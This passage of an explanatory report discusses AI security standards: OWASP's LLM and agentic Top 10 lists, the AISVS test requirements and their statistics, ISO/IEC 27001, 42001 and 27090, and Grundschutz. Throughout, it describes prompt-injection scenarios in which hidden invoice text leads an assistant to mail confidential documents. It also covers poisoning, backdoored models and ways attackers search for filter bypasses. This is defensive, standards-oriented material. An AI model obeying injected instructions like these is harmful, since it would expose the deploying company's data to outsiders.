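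| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | The company downloads a model that is not what its description claims |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Someone plants a false payment date in the document store |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Cheap requests trigger long, expensive chains of reasoning and tool calls |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | It invents a payment date and sends it to the printer |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | A user extracts the operator's instructions and the descriptions of the tools |
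| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | The document search ignores access rights and returns another department's files |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | The application displays unchecked output, and a script in it runs in the clerk's browser |

The project put several newer attacks into existing categories. For example, instructions hidden in an image or a sound file count as prompt injection. But the numbering has changed. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, points out that LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption, so a test report that cites LLM06 without a year is ambiguous. An appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, CWE and OWASP's own severity scoring system, AIVSS.

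To illustrate how far a quarter of the weight can move an entry, suppose each risk has two invented scores from 0 to 100, one from the vote and one from the incident record.

| Risk (invented scores) | Vote | Incidents | 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 4 | 76 |
| Information disclosure | 72 | 80 | 74 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| Some other risk | 50 | 20 | 42.5 |

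Misinformation trails the other risk by 20 points in the vote, which puts it 15 points behind in the total. It leads by 70 points on incidents, which adds 17.5 points and moves it ahead. Prompt injection narrowly stays first with almost no incidents. With equal weights, it would score 52 and drop behind disclosure (76) and misinformation (60), so the order at the top can depend on the ratio of the weights, which OWASP chose rather than measured.

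The ranking also depends on whether OWASP averaged ranks or scores. If it had averaged ranks, prompt injection, which was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, would have come out at 3.5 at best. Disclosure, if it was second in both, would have come first with 2. The published order suggests that OWASP combined scores of some kind.

The LLM incident data are weaker than the test results behind OWASP's web Top 10, which show what share of applications had each weakness. The incident data can't show a comparable rate because nobody knows how many AI applications attackers tried to exploit or how often. A low count can therefore mean few attempts, few successes or few reports.

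### Why prompt injection left so few records

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. The project leaders attribute this to a "defense effect". They write that teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

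Vulnerability databases are a poor place to look for prompt injection. If a forged invoice misleads a company's own assistant, there is no shared product to assign a CVE number to, and the company has little reason to tell the public. Even HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, a widely used product, had no CVE number in its case record. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, with growth across language model tools, the servers that connect models to tools, and older machine learning and graphics-processor software. Many of these will be ordinary flaws in software that runs alongside a model.

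Classification may lower the count further, because prompt injection is a cause, while several other entries describe consequences. When a hidden instruction gets the assistant to mail out ten invoices, the incident fits Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency equally well. A short public report will probably describe the leaked invoices, because the victim noticed them. A classifier that assigns one category per report would then file it under disclosure.

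The victim of a prompt injection may also notice nothing, since the clerk never sees the white text and the log shows a normal call to the mail tool. Anyone who receives a false answer can find the error by checking, so false answers would be recorded more often than prompt injections. This could explain the other large disagreement in OWASP's data. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it came near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list. A database of AI harms also collects false answers whether or not anyone attacked the system.

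A separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, shows how much the rules for inclusion matter. It has more than 7,000 entries, about as many as OWASP's, and includes real breaches, published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and reproducible findings by red teams. It also has an entry for each type of probe in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. Under such rules, prompt injection could gain hundreds of entries even if it had harmed no one.

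Test attacks on well-defended systems could show whether the low incident count reflects good defences or missing records. Most attacks should fail if defences explain the count, whereas if records are missing, attacks should often succeed while the databases stay nearly empty. OWASP's advice implies that testers would at least fool the model: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Wilson adds that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences could still explain the low count if companies have become good at keeping a fooled model from doing damage, since an attack without damage seldom becomes an incident. But companies also work hard to prevent leaks, and disclosure still ranks high in both the vote and the incidents.

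Prompt injection's first place is therefore a judgement by practitioners, and a reasonable one. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo notes in ReversingLabs that each countermeasure makes an attack less likely but does not rule it out. The incident record neither supports nor refutes the ranking. The record would be more useful if companies that run AI applications reported attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

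Misinformation probably deserved to rise in the ranking, even if the count exaggerates it. The project used to treat it mainly as users trusting fluent text too much, but a model's output now often goes straight to another program. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The same kind of mistake could do more harm in an assistant that pays invoices.

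### Component or actor

OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. The LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. Both lists apply to the company assistant because it can query payments and send mail. If it only summarised invoices for the clerk, the LLM list would be enough.

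That list begins with Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker gets an agent to pursue a different aim, according to Auth0's summary. Next come Tool Misuse & Exploitation, Identity & Privilege Abuse, and Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. The list overlaps heavily with the LLM list. The hidden line in the printer's invoice is Prompt Injection on the LLM list and, once the assistant acts on it, Agent Goal Hijack on the agentic list. An account with too many rights could count as Excessive Agency or as Identity & Privilege Abuse. OWASP advises developers to read both lists because many real incidents fall on the boundary between them.

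The boundary between the LLM list and the agentic list was easier to draw when most applications were chatbots. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a maker of password software, told ReversingLabs that by 2026 agents had become the norm. If so, the LLM list, which treats the model as a component, covers a shrinking share of what companies run. Excessive Agency, now third on that list, is itself a risk of models that act. The two lists are also ranked separately, so a developer with limited time cannot tell from them whether the fourth entry on the LLM list is more urgent than the second on the agentic list.

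### AISVS 1.0

The company can learn from a ranking that excessive agency is a common problem, but not whether its own assistant has it. To find out, it can check the assistant against the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). OWASP released version 1.0 at its Vienna conference on 24 June 2026, according to Xygeni's *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026).

Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, according to OWASP's repository. Xygeni reports 514 in 14 chapters, and OWASP (2026) announced more than 400, also in 14 chapters, in its conference programme. These higher figures probably come from the drafts, which were longer.

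Three chapters cover a model's training data, its supply chain, and how the organisation manages changes to it. Others cover the model's inputs and outputs, the memory and document stores it uses, and its resistance to deliberately misleading input. Infrastructure, access control and monitoring, which are topics familiar to security auditors, have a chapter each. The remaining two cover agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools.

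Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in production. The company assistant would belong at Level 2 because it has access to payments and mail. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other targets that attract sophisticated attackers.

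OWASP took much of this from its web standard, ASVS, including the three levels and the rule that a tester must be able to verify every requirement. ASVS 5.0 has no requirements on AI because its creators thought the subject was "worth a separate standard", as SoftwareMill reports. AISVS in turn leaves out general application security. OWASP's preface to the March 2026 draft leaves session management and protection against SQL injection to ASVS, and governance and risk management to others such as ISO.

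The exclusion keeps AISVS short, but a tester of the company assistant needs both AISVS and ASVS. AISVS covers whether the assistant may use the payment query at all, while ASVS covers the protection needed if the model writes SQL into that query as a supplier's name. An assistant could meet all 191 AISVS requirements and still have a login page that anyone can bypass, so buyers should ask suppliers for more than AISVS compliance.

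There is little evidence yet on whether the standard makes systems safer. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026), by two consultants, describes sending AISVS questions to development teams before they build anything. The consultants report better discussions and fewer redesigns but give no figures. The benefit is plausible, since deciding early how to separate one user's memory from another's takes less work than rebuilding a finished system. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* recommends the standard for audits, penetration tests and purchasing. Beard works for LRQA, an assurance firm that sells such tests.

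### Three requirements in a tester's hands

Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The number means version 1.0, chapter 9, section 4, requirement 3. Credentials are the keys or tokens the assistant uses to identify itself to the mail server, and rotating them means replacing them so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. The tester asks for the schedule, say every 30 days, looks up the issue date of the current key and tries an old one. If the current key is 12 days old and the server rejects the old one, the assistant passes. Another tester would reach the same verdict because the test doesn't depend on the model's answers.

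OWASP made this requirement easier to test by shortening it. The April 2026 draft, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, also called for rotation at signs of compromise, with rapid revocation and quarantine, so a tester would have had to judge what counts as a sign of compromise and how fast is rapid. The drawback of the shorter version is that a company can pass by changing its keys every five years, since that is a defined schedule.

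The same draft requires a gate that blocks privileged or irreversible actions until a person approves them. The examples include financial transfers and external notifications, so the assistant's email to the printer should qualify. A tester can check the gate without tricking the model, by sending the software outside the model an unapproved tool call like one the model would write and seeing whether the email goes out. The result is again repeatable because the gate is ordinary code. The test does not show whether the clerk reads the approval request before clicking, though under a related requirement the application must at least display the full recipient and content.

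Under requirement 11.2.4 of the March draft, *C11 Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, robustness evaluations must use adaptive attacks, which testers design to defeat the defences in place, and must confirm "no measurable robustness loss across releases". For the company assistant, a tester would study the filter that screens for hidden instructions, write invoices to get past it, and compare how often they succeed against the old and new releases.

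Every step of that leaves room for choice. A beginner with an afternoon will write different malicious invoices from an expert with a month. Suppose the old release obeys 3 of 300 malicious invoices and the new one obeys 6. The rate has doubled, but a difference that small could easily be chance, so the tester has not measured a statistically significant loss. With only ten invoices per release, hardly any loss would be measurable, so a release would pass a careless test more easily than a thorough one.

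### What 300 clean trials are worth

Because a model's output varies, a tester has to estimate how often it fails. Suppose the assistant receives 300 invoices with hidden instructions and obeys none of them. Let p be the probability that it obeys the instructions in any one invoice. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95 percent confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

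For 300 trials the bound is 1 percent. If the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and every request contains a hidden instruction, as every test invoice did, a perfect test result is compatible with up to 100 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would require 30,000 clean trials. If only one request in a thousand contains a hidden instruction, the 300 trials limit failures to one in ten days, which is still a lot when each failure exposes ten invoices to the wrong people.

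A pass-or-fail verdict hides this. An assistant that obeys one hidden instruction in a thousand has a 74 percent chance of passing a test of 300 trials that allows no failures, so two careful testers could examine the same system and reach opposite verdicts. A single failure turns a pass into a fail, even though it raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

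A requirement could account for chance by specifying the number of trials and the maximum failure rate. The March draft partly does this in requirement 11.1.3, which has an automated evaluator measure the rate of harmful output and flag any regression beyond "a defined threshold". But the company sets that threshold itself, as it does the schedule for its keys.

The bound of 3/n holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones, whereas an attacker searches for an input that works. Suppose that one wording in a million gets past the assistant every time. A test of 300 random wordings has a 0.03 percent chance of including it. An attacker who finds it, perhaps by refining failed attempts on a similar model they run themselves, can put it into every invoice. The assistant will then fail on all of those invoices, although the test result was correct for the inputs it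 covered.

Persistence alone also helps an attacker. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 invoices has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning from failures. Limits on the number of attempts are therefore part of the defence, and a test result means little without them.

Adversarial testing can instead measure how much effort an attack requires. "Two experienced testers who knew the filter found nothing in ten days" is a useful finding about an assistant, but it is hard to record as a simple pass, and it loses value when the provider replaces the model or somebody publishes a better attack method.

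Mathematical proof would avoid sampling, and requirement 11.2.5 in the draft mentions it for safety-critical components. One method, interval bound propagation, starts with a small range around every input value, such as each pixel of a scanned invoice, and calculates which outputs the network can produce. If none of them changes the verdict from "forged" to "genuine", no attacker can succeed within that range. The draft limits this to models whose architecture supports it. The proof also requires a definition of a small change, which is natural for pixels. A sentence hidden in an invoice does not fit such a definition, so a proof for the fraud filter would not protect the assistant that reads the text.

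*Security of AI-Systems*, a guide to certifying and verifying neural networks, states that software testing methods do not transfer directly to AI systems and that IT security methods alone do not fully protect them. This applies to some AISVS requirements more than others. Requirements on keys, approvals and permissions concern the software around the model, so a tester can check them with conventional methods. Tests of the model's own behaviour give less certain results.

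### Checking actions as they happen

If no test can show beforehand that the model will resist, the company can check each action before the model takes it. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The project wants the standard to extend the existing guidance on agents towards enforcement at run time. AISVS lists what testers should look for before or between releases, while enforcement at run time would block a forbidden email when the assistant tries to send it.

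Larry Maccherone of the firm Lumenize is sceptical of this approach. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new at every run, and that companies would do better to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt than to add more gates. The objection is strong for long tasks in which each step looks harmless and only the sequence does damage. It is weaker for the company assistant because the mail tool has only a few settings, even though nobody can foresee what the model will write. A rule that invoices may go only to addresses on the supplier list holds however the model arrived at its request, while quick detection would come too late to stop an email that has already been sent.

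The AI Exchange is OWASP's reference work on threats to AI systems and the controls against them. It also covers privacy and tools for red teams. It gives developers practical detail on threats. For example, its *2. Input threats* recommends logging the model version and any filtering along with each input and output, so that an investigator can later reconstruct what happened.

According to SANS, a security training organisation, the Exchange has also introduced a shared taxonomy that links terms and controls across the standards in MOSAIC, a cooperation between AI security initiatives. A company that has tested its assistant against AISVS could use the taxonomy to find the matching controls in another standard without comparing the texts line by line. The taxonomy is available in beta.

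## ISO standards: management systems, AI threat guidance and certification

A tester can check the company assistant against AISVS, but someone in the company has to order the test, pay for it and decide what happens if the assistant fails. Management system standards cover these decisions. ISO/IEC 27001 covers them for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI more broadly, and a company can be certified against either. ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, is a guide to attacks on AI systems, and companies cannot be certified against it.

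### How ISO/IEC 27001 works

A company that adopts ISO/IEC 27001 first decides which parts of the business and which systems its management system will cover. This scope can be the whole company or a single data centre. Within it, the company identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information. It gives each risk an owner, estimates how likely and how serious it is, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand. The standard prescribes no formula for this, but ANSI, the American standards institute, points to the companion document ISO/IEC 27005 for guidelines on managing such risks.

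If a risk is too high, the company usually adds controls. It can take them from any source, but must compare them with Annex A of the standard to check that it hasn't overlooked any necessary ones. The annex lists the 93 controls that ISO/IEC 27002 describes in detail. They are grouped into four themes, which Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* lists as organisational, people, physical and technological. The company records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists every control it considers necessary, why it is needed and whether it is in place. The statement must also justify leaving out any control in the annex.

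The company then audits itself at planned intervals, and top management reviews the results. If the company wants a certificate, an outside auditor first reads the documents and then checks a sample of what the company does in practice, for example by asking for the records of five recent software changes. The auditor returns every year for a smaller check and every third year for a full one.

The auditor checks whether the company follows its own process and whether the controls work as the statement of applicability describes. The company itself decides which risks are tolerable. An auditor can object to a careless assessment, but not to a well-documented decision to accept a risk that another company would find alarming.

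### Three controls reread for the assistant

Annex A has no control specific to AI. The standard still applies to the company assistant if it is in scope, as it does to any other information system, but several controls must be reinterpreted for it.

Control 5.22 covers monitoring suppliers and managing changes to their services. For a hosting firm, this might mean reading the monthly availability report and checking that the firm's certificate is still valid. With a model provider, the most important change is a new model behind the same interface. The company therefore needs a contract that gives it notice of such a change and keeps the old model available long enough to repeat its tests on the new one. It also needs to know what the provider does with the invoices it receives.

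Change management, control 8.32, is harder to transfer. Ordinary software behaves differently after someone releases new code or alters a setting, so requiring approval for those actions catches most changes. The assistant's behaviour also depends on the operator's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the documents it retrieves. The company can approve instructions and tool descriptions like code, but invoices arrive all day, and nobody can approve each one as a change to the system. One workable way to apply the control is to restrict who and what can write to the document store, treat the documents as untrusted, and put the remaining protection on the tools.

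Control 8.29 requires security testing during development and before acceptance but does not specify a method. A web application usually gets a scan and perhaps a penetration test, and developers then fix the findings. For the assistant, the company also has to decide how many malicious invoices to try and what failure rate to accept. It has to repeat the test when the provider changes the model, even if its own developers have changed nothing, so this control only works if the supplier contract requires the provider to give notice of model changes.

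An extract from the company's statement of applicability might look like this:

| Control | Applies | Reason | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.22 Supplier services | Yes | The provider can replace the model | Contract requires 60 days' notice |
| 8.29 Security testing | Yes | Invoices may contain hidden instructions | Tests run before each release and each model change |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | The company buys a finished model and commissions no development | Not applicable |
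| 8.32 Change management | Yes | Edits to the instructions alter the assistant's behaviour | A second person approves each edit |
| Company's own control | Yes | A hidden instruction may trigger the mail tool | The tool sends invoices only to addresses on the supplier list |

The last control would do most to prevent the loss of the invoices, and it doesn't come from the annex. A company that leaves hidden instructions out of its risk assessment would have no reason to add it, and could still get its certificate if the auditor didn't think of them either.

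### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI. It shares its clause structure with ISO/IEC 27001, so a company can use the same internal audits and management reviews for both. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, expects that a company with a security management system can add one for AI with little effort.

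The main difference is that ISO/IEC 27001 protects the organisation's information, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation also assesses how its AI systems may affect individuals and society. For the assistant, the company would name someone responsible, document the data the system uses, and consider what happens to a small printing firm if the assistant wrongly tells it that payment will be a month late. The online guide *ISO/IEC 42001* counts 38 controls in the standard's annex and notes that technical security controls fall under ISO/IEC 27001.

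There are good reasons for this division. The same text has to suit both a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis and a shop that uses it for recommendations, and many of the harms it addresses, such as unfair decisions, need no attacker. The right security measures differ from system to system, and ISO/IEC 27001 already has a procedure for choosing them. But the division can easily mislead buyers, because a supplier certified only to ISO/IEC 42001 may have a well-run AI programme and still have an assistant that follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

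Pötsch finds that the ISO standards do not clearly define the border between the two management systems. For example, a false payment date in a stored contract could be a data quality problem for the AI team or tampering for the security team, and each team may expect the other to deal with it. Pötsch suggests sorting the security controls into those that already cover AI risks, those that need a supplement and those that are missing, and proposes new modules for Germany's IT-Grundschutz to fill the gap.

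### ISO/IEC 42006 and the auditors

Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023 that no standard adequately described the competence needed to audit, certify or test AI systems. They warned that unqualified assessors could judge systems badly and even distort the market. A project on auditors of AI management systems was in preparation, but they could not tell whether it would be enough.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, these requirements cover auditor competence, the calculation of audit time and certification documents. The rule on audit time matters because organisations choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Without a common minimum, a body could win customers by offering a cheaper audit that is too short to find problems.

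ISO/IEC 42006 closes only part of the gap. Auditors of a management system read records and interview staff, and the standard does not cover testing whether a model resists a skilled attacker. It also doesn't apply to ISO/IEC 27001 audits, even when an AI assistant is in scope. Those audits follow ISO/IEC 27006-1, whose 2024 edition became binding on certification bodies at the end of March 2026, according to Bright Defense.

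### The threats and mitigations in ISO/IEC 27090

ISO (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the publication date of ISO/IEC 27090. The document is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems. It explains the consequences of attacks specific to these systems throughout their life cycle, and how to detect and mitigate such attacks.

IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) gives the fullest open account of the standard's contents. The main part of the standard covers the application of information security to AI, then types of compromise, then mitigations. It includes at least a dozen threats, among them poisoning of data and models, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

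Other threats are less familiar. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data, which could reveal that somebody was a patient at a certain clinic. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs some of the training data from the model's answers. Output injection passes an attack through the model's output to whatever receives it, such as the clerk's browser.

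The clause on mitigations also covers how they interact with each other and with the threats. A measure against one attack can also help against others or cause problems elsewhere. If the company limits how many scans one sender can submit to its fraud filter, it slows down both an attacker who is copying the filter and one who is searching for a forgery that gets past it. Hiding the filter's confidence score keeps an attacker from learning how close a forgery came, but it also keeps the clerk from seeing which genuine invoices were borderline. Detailed logs of the assistant's context help investigators but also create another copy of confidential text.

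Annex A maps attacks to life cycle stages and assets. The following table shows what such a mapping could look like for the company's two AI systems, with an added last column.

| Attack | Stage | Asset at risk | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Development | The model's behaviour | Model provider |
| False document in the store | Operation | The assistant's answers | Company |
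| Evasion | Operation | The fraud filter's verdict | Developer of the filter, company |
| Membership inference | Operation, through queries | Confidentiality of the training data | Whoever trained the model |
| Theft of parameters | Development or operation | The model itself | Whoever stores the model |
| Prompt injection | Operation | Documents and tools within the assistant's reach | Company, model provider |

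The mapping shows the company where to focus its effort. The company can do little about the first row except choose its provider carefully, but it is fully responsible for the second.

Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. A security team that knows denial of service can treat a sponge example as the same attack with a different input. A downloaded model with a back door resembles a malicious software package. Such comparisons help a team decide who should handle a threat, but they can suggest the wrong remedy. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but a model's context has no equivalent of the parameterised query that stops SQL injection. A third annex covers federated machine learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each sends only its changes to the model, so the others cannot inspect the data behind a malicious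 change.

### A guide to deliberate attacks

IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on capable, malicious outsiders and largely omitting design flaws, accidents and insiders. The standard also doesn't cover attackers who use AI as a tool, as the people behind Anthropic's 832 banned accounts did. Its title has narrowed since 2023, when Bezombes and colleagues listed the project as guidance on "security threats and failures". The published version replaces "failures" with "compromises".

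This gap matters less for a company that already uses ISO/IEC 27001, because its risk assessment should include accidents and dishonest employees. It is more serious for accidents peculiar to AI. If the assistant invents a payment date without an attacker's involvement, ISO/IEC 27090 offers little help, although false output came near the top of OWASP's incident record. The company would have to use ISO/IEC 42001 or OWASP for guidance on such errors.

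ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a supplier that advertises itself as "certified to ISO 27090" is claiming a certification that does not exist. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that following the guidance creates no presumption of conformity with European law, and that a separate draft, prEN 18282, is meant to provide objective criteria for conformity. The advice can still become binding indirectly. If a company copies a mitigation from ISO/IEC 27090 into its statement of applicability, the ISO/IEC 27001 auditor will check it like any other control. The auditor can also ask about the threats listed in the new document, so a risk assessment that ignores prompt injection is harder to defend than it was a year ago.

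### Four years of drafting

Work on the standard began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and was still at the preparatory stage in March 2023. The ballot on the draft had closed by 10 July 2025. ISO registered the final draft on 12 March 2026 and published the standard seven months later. Much of this time is due to the approval procedure. The technical committee must first reach consensus. According to ISO, at least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote must then approve the draft, and later the final draft. IsecT says in *AI security standard 27090* that the process usually takes three years or more.

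The guidance came late. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that security requirements should be in place before vulnerable systems are widely deployed. By October 2026 companies had been running assistants for years. The problems with OpenClaw became public months after the ballot on the draft, yet MITRE took only about two weeks to analyse them in ATLAS terms. None of the threats IsecT names is specific to an agent's memory or to the skills that users install, though its list is only a selection.

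The delay kept less knowledge from companies than the dates suggest. Van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board in *OWASP's role in standardization* that the AI Exchange had contributed its security framework to ISO/IEC 27090. The Exchange is free and now runs to 383 pages, while ISO's April 2025 draft had 46 pages and cost about 77 euros. A company that wanted advice in 2024 could get much of it from the Exchange. The extent of the Exchange's influence on the standard is uncertain because the evidence comes from OWASP and from van der Veer, who founded the Exchange. If the standard did borrow from the Exchange, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is correct.

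The long procedure mainly makes the standard more authoritative. A buyer in Japan and a supplier in Brazil can cite a fixed edition in a contract, whereas the Exchange changes constantly. National bodies from many countries have had the chance to object, so the text is harder to dismiss as one vendor's opinion. IsecT hopes ISO will build on the good parts in later editions, as it has with its best standards, but leaves open whether this standard will succeed.

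These benefits matter most for the parts that change slowly. A definition of data poisoning agreed in 2026 will probably still be usable in 2031, but advice on detecting prompt injection may be out of date much sooner. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, so it would make sense to revise the mitigations more often and leave the record of new techniques to ATLAS, which has monthly releases.

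### ENISA's argument after ISO/IEC 27090

Writing for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues argued that AI is in essence software, so general standards apply once someone explains how. Their example was data poisoning, which quality standards cover as data manipulation. ISO/IEC 27090 is the closest thing so far to such an explanation. It has about a page on poisoning and an annex that connects AI attacks with conventional ones.

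They also named limits to their argument. One was that the right measures depend on the particular system. The new standard's mapping to life cycle and assets makes that analysis easier, but the company still has to do it. Another was the risk that security committees and AI committees would write competing standards for the same property, such as robustness. ISO/IEC 27090 comes from a security committee and ISO/IEC 42001 from an AI committee, but IsecT reports that ISO/IEC 27090 draws on ISO/IEC 42001, so there has been some coordination.

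Measurement remains a problem. Bezombes and colleagues suggested that users could detect trouble by monitoring a classifier's known error rates. If a fraud filter that normally catches 95 percent of forged test invoices catches only 70 percent one week, someone may have tampered with it. They noted that this works better against large-scale attacks than against specific ones. A single forged invoice that gets through would hardly change the rate. Assistants that write free text and call tools have no agreed error rate to monitor.

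The state of research was a further limit. Bezombes and colleagues observed that published results on defences are often not comparable, so it is unclear which defences work under which conditions. A consensus document cannot settle that, and a page of advice on prompt injection may give the false impression that it has. Systems that keep learning in operation pose a harder problem. They would require continuous validation of data and, where a certificate is needed, continuous certification, which an annual audit cannot provide.

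The argument is convincing for most of an AI system, including its accounts, logs, network connections and stored files. ISO/IEC 27090 helps engineers recognise an attack on the model itself, but the quality of the defences it can recommend is limited by the research behind them.

### What a certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an accredited body examined the management system within a stated scope and found that it met the standard. A buyer should read the scope first. If it covers only the supplier's data centre, the certificate may not apply to the development team that built the assistant. The buyer should then ask for the statement of applicability, which shows whether the supplier considered any AI risks.

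The evidence on whether certified organisations suffer fewer incidents is poor. A thesis by Pandey addresses the question most directly, comparing certified and non-certified organisations across 40 major data breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the control areas most relevant to preventing breaches. That may help a company set priorities, but a sample of breaches cannot show how often certified organisations avoid them. Suppose 10 of the 40 victims held a certificate. Certified organisations would have done better than average if half of all comparable organisations held one, but much worse if only one in twenty did.

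*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification and found that share prices rose more than market movements would explain. Investors apparently value the certificate, perhaps because it brings in business. ControlForge's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2026) notes that many supplier contracts require it. Mirtsch et al. surveyed 125 certified companies in Germany about their motives, the effects of certification and the obstacles. The survey had no uncertified companies for comparison, and companies that have paid for a certificate have some reason to rate it favourably.

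A simple comparison of incident rates between certified and uncertified companies would also mislead. Companies often improve their security after an attack, so recent victims may well be certified. Certified companies may also find and record incidents that others miss, and they may be larger and so more attractive targets. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* describes the first problem in survey data from Israeli firms. In such data, firms with more precautions often report more incidents, and the researchers knew of no earlier econometric evidence that investing in security makes incidents less likely.

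They corrected for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that leads firms to take precautions but has no other influence on whether they suffer an incident. They derived it from survey questions about a cybersecurity directive. With this correction, firms that adopted more controls were less likely to suffer a breach. The result assumes that the directive affected incidents only through the controls. It would be distorted if, say, firms that paid attention to the directive were also better at noticing attacks. Still, it is the best evidence here that controls work, though a certificate is only an indirect sign that a firm has them.

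Sample size is another obstacle. If certification lowered a company's yearly risk of a serious incident from 5 to 4 percent, researchers would need about 6,700 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in one year at the usual significance level. If it halved the risk to 2.5 percent, about 900 per group would be enough. Following the same companies over several years would help. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) does this for the reverse question of how firms change their security after an attack.

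Product certificates are easier to study because each one names a product, so researchers can look up the vulnerabilities later found in it. *sec-certs* (2023) provides software that collects this data for two such schemes, Common Criteria and FIPS 140, and notes that earlier research on certification was mostly qualitative. But a product certificate is valid only for a fixed configuration, so an assistant whose provider replaces the model twice a year would spend much of its time running a version the certificate doesn't cover.

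There appears to be no study of incidents for ISO/IEC 42001. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two empirical papers on the standard, which cover the benefits that Brazilian logistics experts see in it and its effect on organisational practices. The standard is only three years old, and few organisations have held a certificate for long. A useful study would also need certified and uncertified companies to report their AI incidents in the same way, but most companies have no duty to report a misled AI assistant.

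## IT-Grundschutz, C5 and the German audit criteria for AI

ISO/IEC 27001 leaves each company to identify its own AI risks. IT-Grundschutz, whose certificates are based on that standard, is meant to spare its users most of this work. The German BSI, which publishes IT-Grundschutz, also writes criteria that outside auditors use to examine cloud services and, more recently, AI systems. For both IT-Grundschutz and the audit criteria, the BSI has to decide in advance what a typical system looks like and what threatens it, which is difficult for AI.

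### From a list of systems to a list of requirements

A Grundschutz user first decides which part of the organisation to protect and lists its business processes, applications, servers, networks and rooms. The user then rates how much protection each process needs. Applications and servers inherit the highest rating of any process that depends on them, so a server that handles both the canteen menu and the payroll gets the payroll's rating.

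The next step is modelling, which means choosing every module that fits. Orbiq's *BSI IT-Grundschutz 2026* gives the total as 111 modules. According to ComConsult (2024), the choice mostly depends on the technology in use, apart from basic organisational and planning tasks. The user then records, with a concrete explanation, whether the organisation meets each requirement in the chosen modules. An organisation that can only manage small steps may start with a particularly valuable part of its IT.

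In the last step, users do their own risk analysis for systems that have high protection needs, that no module fits, or that are used in ways a module does not cover. The company assistant can query payments and read contracts, so its protection needs alone probably require a risk analysis.

### The assistant in the 2023 compendium

The 2023 edition of the compendium has no module on AI. Pötsch's proposal for new modules was meant to fill this gap. In the meantime, users can divide an AI system into components and look for a module for each one. Hardam (2025) does this for a company chatbot in *Chatbots im Betriebsalltag*, a talk for the German consultancy HiSolutions.

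| Part of the chatbot | Main risks, according to Hardam | Existing modules |
|---|---|---|
| User's computer | Prompt injection, stored data | Clients, staff training, web applications |
| Firewall and router | Poor separation of networks | Firewall |
| Web front end | Web attacks, faulty logins and permissions | Web applications, access management, patches and changes |
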